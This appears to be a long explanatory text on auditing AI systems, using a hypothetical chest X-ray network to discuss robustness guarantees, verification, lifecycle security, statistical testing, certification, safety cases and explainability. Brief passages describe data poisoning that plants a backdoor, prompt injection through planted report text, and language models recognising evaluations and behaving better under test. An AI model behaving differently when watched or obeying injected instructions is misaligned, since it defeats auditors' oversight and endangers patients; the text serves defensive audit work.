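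The trial was meant to test whether an auditor can get from a general requirement to a clear verdict, and it showed that this is possible for these requirements. The failures don't show how good commercial sign assistants are, because the team trained its network only on unaltered images. Adding images with rain or attacks to the training data would probably have helped.

It also shows how much depends on how the blanks are filled in. A manufacturer that could choose its own worst case might pick light drizzle. The procedure therefore requires a justification for each choice, and Alagarswamy and colleagues say that a real audit would need experts to judge the 90% limit and the realism of the simulated rain. They give the limit on the attack's changes to the image as 0.3 but do not say how to measure those changes. Depending on the measure, 0.3 could mean an invisible change to the whole image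 or an obvious one to every pixel.

All the tests took place on a computer. The attack altered image files, but a real attacker would more likely alter the sign itself, which the researchers consider the greater threat. They wanted the next round of tests to include real hardware, test sites and industrial systems.

The successor project, AIMobilityAudit, was due to run until September 2024, with the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik as an additional partner. Von Twickel listed its aims as more complex systems, tests of existing countermeasures and a technical guideline for vehicle approval. In eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*, BSI's Silke Bargstädt-Franke says that nobody can develop such testing standards on paper, because practical problems show up only in operation.

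The consultancy ADVISORI reports in *Digital attack surfaces in the car* that the project produced a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria. This fits the title of a technical guideline that BSI submitted to a United Nations working party on vehicle rules in January 2025, *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025). If the guideline is the project's main result, manufacturers now have a method for arriving at a figure like the 90% in the trial, but no agreed figure. ADVISORI still sees significant gaps in verifiable requirements, though it also sells advice on meeting such requirements.

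At the time of the trial, Alagarswamy and colleagues found no finished vehicle standard tailored to AI. Manufacturers can now use ISO/PAS 8800 as a structured framework for having the functional safety of AI-based vehicle systems assessed, according to TÜV Rheinland, which offers such assessments.

### A guarantee for one image

A mathematical guarantee can rule out every alteration up to a certain size, including those that no search has found. One way to get it is *randomised smoothing*. For the X-ray network, it would work like this:

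1. A program makes thousands of copies of an X-ray and adds different random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ.
2. The network decides for each copy whether to flag it.
3. The software takes the majority decision as its answer.

Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability of the more common answer on a noisy copy, and p<sub>B</sub> the probability of the other. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the majority decision can't change as long as the alteration to the original image is smaller than

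R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(p<sub>B</sub>)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of normally distributed values lie below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Similarly, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, the radius is

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

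The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel's brightness, where brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

The proof works because the noisy copies of an image overlap heavily with those of a slightly altered version. If the network flags 90% of the first group, it must also flag many of the second. In the worst case, the noisy copies it does not flag all lie in the direction of the alteration. The network then still flags at least a share Φ(1.28 − d/σ) of the altered image's noisy copies, where d is the size of the alteration and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5, this minimum is about 75% for d = 0.3 and 50% for d = 0.64. For larger alterations, the majority could change.

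This argument doesn't depend on the network's layers or weights, so it works for networks of any size. An auditor doesn't know p<sub>A</sub> exactly but can estimate it. If the network flags 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies, the auditor can be about 99.9% confident that p<sub>A</sub> is at least 0.9.

A radius of 0.64 is tiny for an X-ray. If a scanner makes every pixel of a 1,024 by 1,024 image brighter by just one of 256 shades, the size of the change is 1,024/255, or about 4. That is more than six times the radius, though a radiologist would see no difference. A new scanner also changes contrast, sharpness and grain, so its images would lie far outside the radius. The guarantee doesn't cover those images, but the network may still handle them well.

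The auditor could calculate a new radius for each image from the new scanner, but this wouldn't show whether the network's answer is correct, because the radius guarantees only that the answer stays the same. If the network misses a case of pneumonia in an image with a radius of 0.64, it will also miss the case in every altered version of the image within that radius. Auditors should therefore report the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and stable up to a given size of alteration.

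The guarantee also applies only if hospitals run the version that adds random noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise can hide faint details, so the network usually has to train on noisy images and still loses some accuracy. Less noise preserves more detail but tends to give a smaller radius. The company would have to decide how many missed cases to accept in exchange for protection against very small alterations.

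### Formal verification

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system has an exactly stated property. For a neural network, the property could be that changing each pixel of a particular X-ray by up to 0.001 cannot change whether the network flags it. Unlike randomised smoothing, formal verification requires no added noise and leaves no statistical uncertainty.

A simple verifier calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron multiplies one pixel by 2, multiplies another by −1 and adds the results. If the first pixel can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the sum must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier carries these ranges through all the layers. If the lowest possible final score is still above the threshold, the verifier has proved that every image within the ranges stays flagged.

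These ranges are often too wide. Suppose two neurons output the brightness of the same pixel, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two values as independent gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. In a deep network, such errors build up until the final range includes both answers and the check is inconclusive.

More exact methods split the problem into cases. Many neurons pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so the verifier can check each case separately. Forty undecided neurons could produce about a trillion combinations. Good verifiers rule out most of them early, but the calculation can still take too long.

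Verifiers can now settle such questions for many small and medium-sized networks if the allowed changes are tiny. They usually can't for a network with millions of weights and million-pixel inputs, unless its developers trained it to be easy to verify or the question is very narrow. Owotogbe and colleagues say that the computing demands of verification limit how much evidence an audit can collect. A proof may also assume exact arithmetic, while the hospital's processor rounds every result, so the auditor should check that the proof allows for rounding.

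Formal verification can achieve much more with ordinary software, whose code follows explicit rules. The X-ray company could prove that its queue software never loses an image and always moves images scoring above the threshold to the front. This proof would be valuable to a hospital because a lost image can do as much harm as a wrong score. But it wouldn't show whether the network's scores are right. If the network gives a pneumonia patient's image a score of 0.41 and the threshold is 0.50, the queue software won't move the image to the front, even though it is working as proven.

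To prove that the network recognises pneumonia, someone would first have to define pneumonia exactly in terms of pixels. A company with such a definition could write an ordinary program and would hardly need a neural network. A buyer who is told that a product is "formally verified" should ask which property the supplier proved, and for which part of the product.

### Security in each phase

Attackers can target an AI system at any stage of its lifecycle, as BSI's *Automotive Security* points out. A security audit that only tries to fool the finished network would miss many of these attacks.

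| Phase | What the auditor asks | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Who might attack the product, and what could they know and do? | The threat model, and whether each threat in it has a test or countermeasure |
| Data collection | Could someone have planted misleading images? | The origin of each batch, who could add to it, and a sample of images and diagnoses |
| Training | Could a model or program from outside contain a hidden weakness? | The source and hash of each outside component |
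| Evaluation | Which attacks did the testers try, and with what access? | The test reports, and the results of repeating some attacks |
| Deployment | Could someone steal or replace the weights? | Access rights, encryption, and the hash of the installed file |
| Operation | Could someone manipulate images, copy the network, extract patient data or inject instructions? | Limits on queries, records of unusual use, and new attack tests |

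*Poisoned data* are training examples that an attacker has planted or altered, often to create a backdoor. In BSI's example, the attacker adds mislabeled pictures of traffic signs with a yellow sticky note on them. The trained network then misreads signs that carry a note, but tests on ordinary signs barely reveal the problem. The danger is greater if a company uses data or pre-trained models from outside sources, so the X-ray company should examine the images it adds every quarter as carefully as the original ones.

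*Manipulated inputs* reach the system in operation and can cause harm even without deceiving the network. BSI describes attackers who project a traffic sign onto a wall, where a car's AI reads it correctly although it isn't a real sign. In a hospital, someone could store one patient's X-ray under another patient's name. The network might assess the image correctly and still move the wrong patient to the front of the queue. A test with altered pixels would not uncover this, so the auditor also has to check how images get into the system.

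*Model theft* can mean copying the file with the weights or training an imitation on the network's answers. Encryption helps only against copying the file. To hinder imitation, the company can limit how many images a customer may submit, though a busy hospital has good reasons to submit thousands.

*Leaked training data* are a particular concern in medicine. An attacker may be able to tell from a network's answers whether a certain person's X-ray was among the training images. If all those images came from patients with a particular disease, this alone would reveal the person's diagnosis. An auditor can test for this leak by checking whether the network's outputs differ between images it was trained on and comparable new ones. Even if the test finds no difference, a more sophisticated attack might.

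*Injected instructions* are a greater threat to the company's planned assistant than to the X-ray network. The assistant's language model reads earlier reports, and one of them could contain a sentence that looks like an instruction, such as to describe every finding as harmless. Language models don't reliably distinguish text they should work on from instructions they should follow. An auditor can test for this by planting harmless instructions in sample documents and checking whether the assistant follows them. The auditor should also check the assistant's permissions, because they limit what an injected instruction can make it do, such as cancel appointments.

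Auditors don't have time to examine every conceivable attack. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes first rating how concrete each threat is, on four levels from theoretical research to exploitation in practice. Data on car security suggests that this is useful. According to heise online, BSI evaluated 107 reports of vulnerabilities and incidents from February 2024 to March 2025. Of the 59 it could classify, 46 came from security analyses or research, and active exploitation by criminals was rather rare. These figures cover car software in general, not only AI. A threat that could do great harm still deserves attention even if its level is low, because published research can show attackers what to try.

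The auditor also has to decide what counts as part of the system. *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), by the industry association GlobalPlatform, includes the weights, the software that processes inputs and outputs, the interfaces, the other software needed to run the model, and the mechanism for updating and retraining it. GlobalPlatform says a full evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard for IT security, may be difficult for AI systems that keep changing. It recommends its own lighter scheme, SESIP, for a well-defined component in a fixed configuration. This would make an evaluation affordable for the X-ray company, but each quarterly version is a new configuration.

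### Requirements for a robustness audit

Owotogbe and colleagues note that providers who breach the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including robustness, may face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't explain how to audit robustness, so the researchers drew up 44 *meta-requirements*, general requirements that any method for such audits should meet.

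The literature search returned 2,890 results, of which 74 studies met the criteria for relevance and quality. One researcher extracted passages about auditing, grouped similar ones and turned them into requirements, and a second reviewed the work. This produced 43 meta-requirements in 16 categories. From July to August 2026, 128 people with relevant experience rated each meta-requirement on a five-point scale and contributed 586 usable comments.

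Some of the meta-requirements would translate to the X-ray network as follows.

| Meta-requirement | What it could mean for the X-ray network |
|---|---|
| Scope | State the version, scanners and disturbances covered, and justify what the audit leaves out |
| Probing the model | Combine blur and exposure tests with a worst-case search |
| Sources of failure | Find out whether the network relies on the letter in the corner of the image |
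| Failures across layers | Check whether a missed case is due to the network or the software that crops the image |
| Repeated assessment | Test again after retraining, a change of scanner or the discovery of a new attack |
| External components | List the outside models and services, and say how limited access to them restricts the verdict |

Two survey participants suggested the requirement about external components. The researchers found support for it when they went back to the studies, but they added it after the survey, so nobody has rated it.

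Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.20% expressed agreement or strong agreement. The researchers classed 41 of the 43 requirements as strongly supported, meaning a median rating of at least 4 and agreement from at least 75% of participants. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because only 143 of the 1,720 people invited through GitHub and LinkedIn responded, probably those who cared most about the subject. Most of the requirements also describe things that few experts would oppose, such as checking data for errors. Participants rated each requirement separately, so the results don't show which ones they would give up to halve the cost of an audit.

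The researchers acknowledge that their literature search may have missed relevant studies too. To keep the number of results manageable, they searched only for studies that mentioned interviews or surveys as well as practitioners or similar groups. This seems especially likely to have excluded purely technical papers on attacks or verification. Nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the list find more faults.

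The list is still useful for spotting gaps in an audit plan, but it doesn't define when a product should pass. One requirement calls for standard metrics for comparing results, while another calls for tests and thresholds that suit each field. Auditors could reconcile them by measuring blur the same way everywhere and letting people in each field decide how much blur a product must withstand. However, the 44 requirements don't specify who would set that limit for chest X-rays.

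## Performance and safety

The X-ray company claims that its network flags 92% of pneumonia cases and puts patients at no greater risk than an ordinary reading queue does. An auditor can measure the detection rate on a sample of images, but the claim about risk also depends on what happens in the hospital after the network makes a mistake.

### From an error rate to harm

Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, 1,000 of them from patients with pneumonia, and the network fails to flag 80 of these. A miss is harmless if a radiologist reads the image ten minutes later, but if 10% of the missed patients wait more than four hours, the hospital has eight dangerous delays a year. The auditor has to compare that with the old queue. With the same detection rate, the network has made the hospital safer if 30 pneumonia patients a year used to wait that long and the flagged ones no longer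 do, but more dangerous if radiologists used to read every image within an hour.

The radiologist is a second safeguard. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 5% of pneumonia cases, and a flag from the system always prompts a closer look that finds the disease. A case then goes undetected only if both miss it. A company could multiply the system's 8% miss rate by the radiologist's 5% to get 0.4% only if their mistakes were unrelated, but a faint shadow is hard for both to see. However the mistakes are related, both safeguards fail together at most as often as the better one fails alone, and *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses this limit. Here it is 5%, more than twelve times the 0.4% from multiplying. Under the same framework, a small average harm never makes an irreversible one acceptable, so the company couldn't offset a death with thousands of slightly shorter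 waits.

The auditor also has to check that the company measured the right kind of error. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. A model that classifies everyone as healthy is 99% accurate but misses every ill patient.

### What a test without failures proves

Some errors are so serious that a hospital will accept very few of them. Suppose the company claims that its network misses fewer than 1% of severe pneumonia cases. The auditor tests n severe cases, and the network flags them all.

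If the true miss rate is p, the network flags any one case with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For 95% confidence, the auditor wants a network this bad to pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, the auditor needs about 3/p cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p. The exact numbers in *R-BED* are 29 cases for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. One miss raises the number for the 1% limit to 473.

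The 95% means that at most one in twenty networks with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass the test. It doesn't mean that a network that passed is 95% likely to have a miss rate below 1%, because that also depends on how many of the networks companies submit are above that threshold.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this *rule of three* first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug-safety specialists also apply it to subgroups. If only 60 of the auditor's 2,995 cases are children, a result with no misses puts the upper bound on the miss rate for children at about 5%.

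Tests of language models are often too small for the claims people base on them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in 1,000, a set of 313 prompts has a 73.1% chance of finding none. The largest set in the review has 2,100 prompts, and finding no harmful answers with it shows only that the rate is below 0.14%. A service that receives a million such prompts a day could still give about 1,400 harmful answers.

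Sampling alone is impractical for extremely low failure limits. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one failure in a billion requires about three billion runs without a failure. A mathematical proof can reduce this number. If the company proved that its queue software handles every image correctly except for the 0.1% in an unusual format, the auditor would need to sample only those images, and three million runs would be enough. The company has no such proof for the network's diagnoses.

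### When the calculation doesn't apply

These numbers rest on the assumptions that the test cases are independent and come from the domain in which hospitals use the network, that conditions stay the same, and that the system behaves in use as it did in the test.

Cases are *independent* if the result on one does not help predict the result on another. If the auditor's 299 images come from 60 patients, and the network nearly always gets all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the test provides little more information than one with 60 cases. The test images must also be independent of the training data. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known pneumonia network whose developers used 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. They first split the images at random into training and validation data, so the same patients appeared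 in both, and the network memorised features of individual patients. When they accounted for this in a later revision, the network performed worse.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds a similar problem in the zero or near-zero results that AI developers report. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's was based on a count of tasks, with 30 attempts allowed for each. Neither is a count of independent cases from actual use, so an auditor can't divide 3 by it to get an upper bound on the true rate. If a developer reports "0%" without the number of trials or a rule for rounding, the unrounded result might be 0.4%.

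The *domain of use* consists of the conditions and cases that the company's claim covers, and how often each occurs. Suppose half of the pneumonia cases in the company's test were severe, and the network flagged 98% of the severe cases and 86% of the mild ones, which gives the advertised 92%. At a hospital where only a fifth of the cases are severe, the same network would flag 88.4%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes re-weighting existing test results in this way to match the expected use. An auditor can't do this for a group that the test left out.

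Conditions can change after the test, for example when a hospital buys new scanners. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the error rate can then rise by no more than the distance between the old and the new data, as long as the correct diagnosis for any given image stays the same. This distance is the largest difference between the two sets of data in how often any group of images occurs. If 10% of a hospital's pneumonia images now come from a type of scanner it never had before, and nothing else has changed, a miss rate of 8% could rise to at most 18%, though it might not rise at all. Nobody can measure this distance exactly for images with a million pixels.

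The last assumption fails if a system, or the people around it, can tell that a test is under way. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions during it. The X-ray network has no such mechanism unless the company built one. But radiologists may open flagged images faster while an auditor is watching, which would make waiting times look shorter than they normally are.

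Language models can behave differently under test without anyone programming them to do so. In 2026, AI developers reported that newer models show more signs of recognising evaluations. One such sign is a remark in a model's written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. If an auditor tests the X-ray company's planned assistant on invented patients, the language model might detect implausible details and respond more carefully than it would with real patients. In that case, 2,995 clean trials put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate in tests, but neither they nor more trials of the same kind give much information about the failure rate in use.

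An auditor can't rule out that a model behaves better because it recognises a test by searching its written reasoning, since the model may not write down that it has recognised one. It helps to build tests from real requests and to compare the results with a random sample from operation. With white-box access, the auditor can also look for internal signals that accompany the recognition of tests, suppress them and see whether the model behaves worse. A random sample from operation largely solves the problem for everyday errors, because it consists of real use, but not for rare and dangerous situations, which it probably won't contain.

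### TÜV Austria's Trusted AI framework

The inspection company TÜV Austria has built a certification scheme around this kind of statistical test. It has been developing the scheme's catalogue of requirements since 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. The catalogue has three pillars:

- *Secure software development* covers matters such as training for developers, security testing and updates. It sets only a baseline, and systems with relevant security risks need a separate certification.
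- *Functional requirements* are the core. Their 13 sections follow the lifecycle from the definition of the use case to operation, failure handling and documentation.
- *Ethics and data privacy* covers discrimination, accessibility and data protection, and whether anyone should build the system in the first place.

The central idea, *functional trustworthiness*, comes from *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023), which criticized the draft AI Act for demanding a huge volume of documentation but setting no testable quality requirements. The paper called for every assessment to include a definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements, and a statistical test on independent random cases.

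The domain definition describes the intended use, the technical requirements for the inputs and a procedure for drawing random cases. For the X-ray network, it would specify the type of X-ray machine and how patients should be positioned. Schweighofer and colleagues show why the drawing procedure matters using the example of a system that looks for scratches on metal parts, where 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. On a random sample, the system could reach 80% accuracy while getting every red part wrong. If the auditor draws equal numbers of each colour, 80% overall accuracy requires at least 60% accuracy on the red parts. Because people may interpret the written definition differently, the scheme relies on how an "average informed user" would understand it, much as courts do in product liability cases.

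The minimum requirements come from a risk analysis. Nessler and colleagues treat the likelihood of a failure as a target that somebody has to set, whereas engineers usually treat it as given. If the hospital tolerates at most eight dangerous delays among its 1,000 pneumonia patients, and 10% of missed patients wait too long, the network may miss at most 80 patients, or 8%. The company would then have a reason to require that the network detect 92% of cases, other than that it already does.

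The test has to show that the system's success isn't just luck. Suppose the requirement is 90% accuracy and a system gets 94 of 100 cases right. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least this well 11.7% of the time, so the system fails the test at the usual 5% significance level. With 188 correct answers out of 200, also 94%, that probability falls to 3.2% and the system passes.

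Nessler and colleagues want auditors to draw fresh test cases after training has ended, instead of using a fixed set, so that the cases don't influence the system. They admit this can take a lot of effort.

Retraining adds another difficulty, because a company that keeps submitting new versions will eventually get a bad one through by luck. Schweighofer and colleagues propose dividing the permitted 5% risk of error among the versions. With four versions a year, each could get 1.25%. If the January version passes, its share carries over and the auditor tests the April version at 2.5%. If the April version fails, the company loses that 2.5%, and the auditor tests the July version at 1.25%. This limits the total risk, but a company that plans 40 versions over ten years would have to start at 0.125% and need many more test cases.

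The 2021 edition had about 200 requirements and sorted applications into four levels by the worst harm they could cause. Auditors could use it only for the lower two. Applications that could cause deaths started at the third level, so a network that can miss pneumonia would have been excluded. The audit consisted of a document review, interviews and a technical inspection. A certificate was valid for three years, with a monitoring audit every year, and any change to the model required recertification. According to TÜV AUSTRIA's *Trusted AI*, the scheme's website, certification is still limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. This includes the X-ray network but excludes many AI agents.

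Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from several years of audits. Some of them would translate to the X-ray network as follows.

| What the auditors found | A similar mistake with the X-ray network |
|---|---|
| Developers used only data from German-speaking countries for a product meant for all of Europe | The company sells to Spanish hospitals without testing the network there |
| Developers imitated certain operating conditions with filters instead of collecting real images | The company darkens new images to imitate an old scanner |
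| Developers processed the data before separating out the test set | The company uses all its images, including the test images, to choose the contrast settings |
| The test set was too small for a confident conclusion | The test includes only 40 children with pneumonia |
| A good overall result led developers to ignore systematic weaknesses | The network misses most cases in patients with pacemakers |
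| Nobody logged when the fallback took over | The software skips unreadable images, and nobody knows how many |

Most of these mistakes undermine the test itself. A good test result would not have revealed them, so the auditors had to look at how the developers had collected and handled the data. They also found projects where a simple set of rules could have done the job without machine learning. Schweighofer and colleagues don't report how often each mistake occurred.

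The scheme is not accredited and doesn't replace the assessment that the AI Act requires. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from TÜV Austria's joint venture TRUSTIFAI, mentions "numerous projects" but gives no number. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the audits are, because the auditors' notes on the requirements are confidential. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) therefore treats the 2021 publication as a summary and a point of reference. A hospital offered a certified network should ask for the domain definition and the minimum requirements, since a certificate for a 70% requirement would be of little use.

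### Safety cases

A statistical test can support the claim that the network flags at least 90% of pneumonia cases. To support a claim about patients, the company must combine the test with evidence about its software, the hospital's staff and their working hours. A *safety case* sets out how such evidence supports the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting, in the form of a structured argument.

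Safety cases are common in the nuclear industry, and Britain introduced them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The works cited in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) apply them to unmanned aircraft, automated driving and the most capable AI models.

Suppose the company wants to show that patients at the city hospital are at no greater risk than with the old queue. Its safety case might contain these claims:

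| Claim | Evidence | What an auditor might object |
|---|---|---|
| The network flags at least 90% of pneumonia cases | A test on 1,200 fresh cases | None of the images came from the hospital's newest scanner |
| Radiologists read unflagged images within four hours | Waiting times from April to June | The hospital is busiest in winter |
| If the software fails, staff return to the ordinary queue | The record of a drill | The drill took place on a weekday morning, with technicians present |

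The auditor first checks whether the evidence is genuine and supports each claim. The auditor then has the harder task of judging whether patients could be worse off even if all three claims were true. The network wrongly flags 10% of images without pneumonia. If the city hospital has the same numbers as the hospital with 20,000 X-rays, that makes 1,900 false alarms and 920 correct flags a year. A patient with a collapsed lung whom the network doesn't flag would have to wait behind the flagged patients. The company's argument covers only pneumonia patients, so it doesn't support a claim about patients in general, and testing the network further on pneumonia wouldn't fix that.

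Small doubts also add up. If a safety case depends on five claims and the auditor has a 5% doubt about each, the doubt about the conclusion could be as high as 25%. *R-BED* uses such sums as a cautious upper limit when the overlap between the doubts is unknown.

The most serious objection to safety cases is that the people who write them want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. An auditor can counter this by asking a separate team to argue that the system is dangerous and giving that team enough time and access to find evidence.

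Another objection is that a safety case has no natural pass mark. Two competent auditors may agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the argument is convincing. The company and the auditor can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on how much risk is acceptable and which findings would defeat the argument, but the auditor will still need to use some judgement.

The evidence about the most capable AI models may be too weak to show that they are safe. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of accident data, but a developer releasing a new kind of model has no comparable record and has to rely heavily on tests that the model may recognise as tests. The honest conclusion of a safety case might then be that nobody can yet show the model to be safe. That conclusion would be useful if the developer were prepared to delay the release because of it.

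In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and that it requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. If a developer's own employees write and review the safety case, the review is an internal audit and has the same conflict of interest as any other internal audit. Outsiders can test the argument only if the developer gives them the safety case and the evidence behind it.

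## Explainability

The X-ray company also claims that the coloured overlay on each flagged image shows the region that led to the flag. An auditor can check whether that is true and, separately, whether the overlay helps to find faults in the network. An accurate overlay gives the auditor almost no information if it highlights the lungs on every image, and an inaccurate one can still prompt a test that uncovers a real fault.

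According to Verma and colleagues, explainability is a key principle behind the AI Act, but the Act contains no specific techniques or rules for achieving it in an audit. The company and the auditor could agree on a criterion themselves, such as "Covering the highlighted region lowers the score by at least 0.2 on 90% of flagged images, and covering an equally large region elsewhere does so on at most 10%."

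Some models are simple enough for people to read directly. For others, including the X-ray network, developers need a separate method that produces explanations afterwards.

### Models that people can read

Berghoff and colleagues summarise a talk about a controller that keeps a car in its lane with only 19 artificial neurons. Its wiring imitates patterns from the threadworm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons and their connections researchers have mapped completely. According to *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020), the controller receives 32 input values and has 253 connections, so a diagram of it would fit on a page. Each neuron is somewhat more complicated than those in the X-ray network, but there are few enough to study one at a time.

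Ramin Hasani, one of the developers of a sparse recurrent neural network for driving, says in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that the network concentrates on the kerb and the horizon, and that the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) examines a controller of this type and describes one neuron that steers more finely when the car is right of the lane's centre. The researchers found this by plotting the neuron's response against the car's distance from the centre and its angle to the lane. An auditor could check the description by removing the neuron and seeing whether the car steers worse only when it is right of centre.

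An ordinary image network first turns each camera picture into the 32 input values, and the 19 neurons process only those values. Training determines what the values respond to, so they need not correspond to anything a person could name. In the talk's comparison, the controller is about a thousand times smaller than usual, but this covers only the control network.

This limitation would matter more for X-rays. Steering within a lane is fairly simple once the software has worked out the car's position and angle, whereas recognising pneumonia is almost entirely image analysis. If the company attached 19 readable neurons to its image network, an auditor might see that the seventh input value strongly raises the score, but still wouldn't know whether that value responds to cloudy lung tissue or to the letter in the corner.

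The company could make the values meaningful by training the network to output named findings first, such as "cloudy area in the lower left lung", and then using a simple formula to combine them into the final score. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tried this in 2020 on knee X-rays and bird photographs, and their models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. A radiologist can compare each finding with the image. But the network might report a cloudy area partly because of the letter, so the auditor has to test every finding as thoroughly as the final score. The company would also have to pay radiologists to label the findings in its training images.

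Hasani considers it impossible to understand every cell of a larger deep learning model this way. Researchers can now extract some information from the activations of large language models, but they are still far from knowing what each neuron contributes to each answer.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the model computes. A radiologist can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation overlaid on a scan. If the overlay highlights cloudy tissue, the radiologist will probably find it convincing because a doctor would look there too, but the network may have used something else.

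A common test is to cover the highlighted region with a grey rectangle and see how much the network's score changes. Suppose an image scores 0.81. If the score falls to 0.35 when the auditor covers the highlighted region, but stays at about 0.78 when the auditor covers other regions of the same size, this is good evidence that the highlighted region matters. However, the network never saw grey rectangles in training, so it may be reacting to the rectangle itself. The auditor should therefore repeat the test, filling the region with healthy tissue from other X-rays. Also, if a patient has two shadows on the lung and either is enough for a flag, covering one may hardly change the score even though the network uses both.

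Another test is to replace the network's weights with random numbers. The network can then no longer recognise anything, so a faithful overlay should change completely. When Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this with several common explanation methods in 2018, some produced almost the same picture as before. These methods largely traced edges in the image, so on a chest X-ray they would outline the ribs regardless of what the network had learned.

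The auditor can also create a test with a known answer, for example by training a copy of the network on images in which a small white square appears in every pneumonia image and no others. The copy will almost certainly rely on the square, so the overlay should highlight it. Passing this test doesn't prove that the method would reveal a fainter or more complicated pattern.

Explanations in words need a different test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do when someone changes the input. In one example, the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program with a function that picks a random number. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function's range is 2 to 11, but the model usually gave it as 2 to 9. A possible explanation was that the function's input names, "max" and "min", had misled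 the model. If so, neutral names should prevent the mistake. The model made it in 26 of 30 answers with the original names and in 1 of 30 after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

This confirms that the names matter, but it does not confirm every detail of a longer explanation. Karvonen and colleagues assume that many of the explanations their software generates are partly wrong, so they rely only on the measured effects of the changes.

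### An overlay that reveals a shortcut and one that misses it

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that a neural network could identify which hospital system a chest X-ray came from with near-perfect accuracy. Their heatmaps highlighted, among other things, the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image to show left and right.

Suppose an auditor looks at the overlays of 200 flagged images from the university hospital and finds the corner highlighted in 60 of them. When the auditor erases the letter from that corner, 45 of the 60 are no longer flagged. When the auditor adds the letter to 200 images of patients without pneumonia, false alarms rise from 20 to 70. The overlays led the auditor to suspect the letter, and the edited images showed that it influences the flags.

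The company now crops the corners off all images and retrains the network. But the university hospital's scanners also produce images with slightly higher contrast than the others, and the new network uses that to recognise the hospital. Contrast affects the whole image but is most noticeable around the lungs and ribs, so the overlay highlights the chest, just as a radiologist would expect. The overlay may be faithful, because those pixels did raise the score, but it shows only which region affected the score, not which property of that region mattered.

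An auditor could expose this shortcut by changing the contrast and watching the scores, but would first have to suspect that contrast mattered. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods on networks they had deliberately trained to use shortcuts. The methods were ineffective when users didn't know what to look for, especially if the shortcut was inconspicuous, such as a blurred background.

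Another limitation of the company's product is that it shows an overlay only on flagged images. If the network gives pneumonia patients from the rural hospital low scores because their images have lower contrast, nobody sees an overlay for those images. The auditor should ask the company to generate explanations for missed cases too.

### How to build a misleading explanation

The easiest way to mislead an auditor is to draw the overlay with a program that doesn't use the network, such as one that colours the cloudiest part of the lung. Radiologists would find the overlay convincing, but the auditor could detect the deception with the random-weights test, because randomizing the network's weights would not change the overlay.

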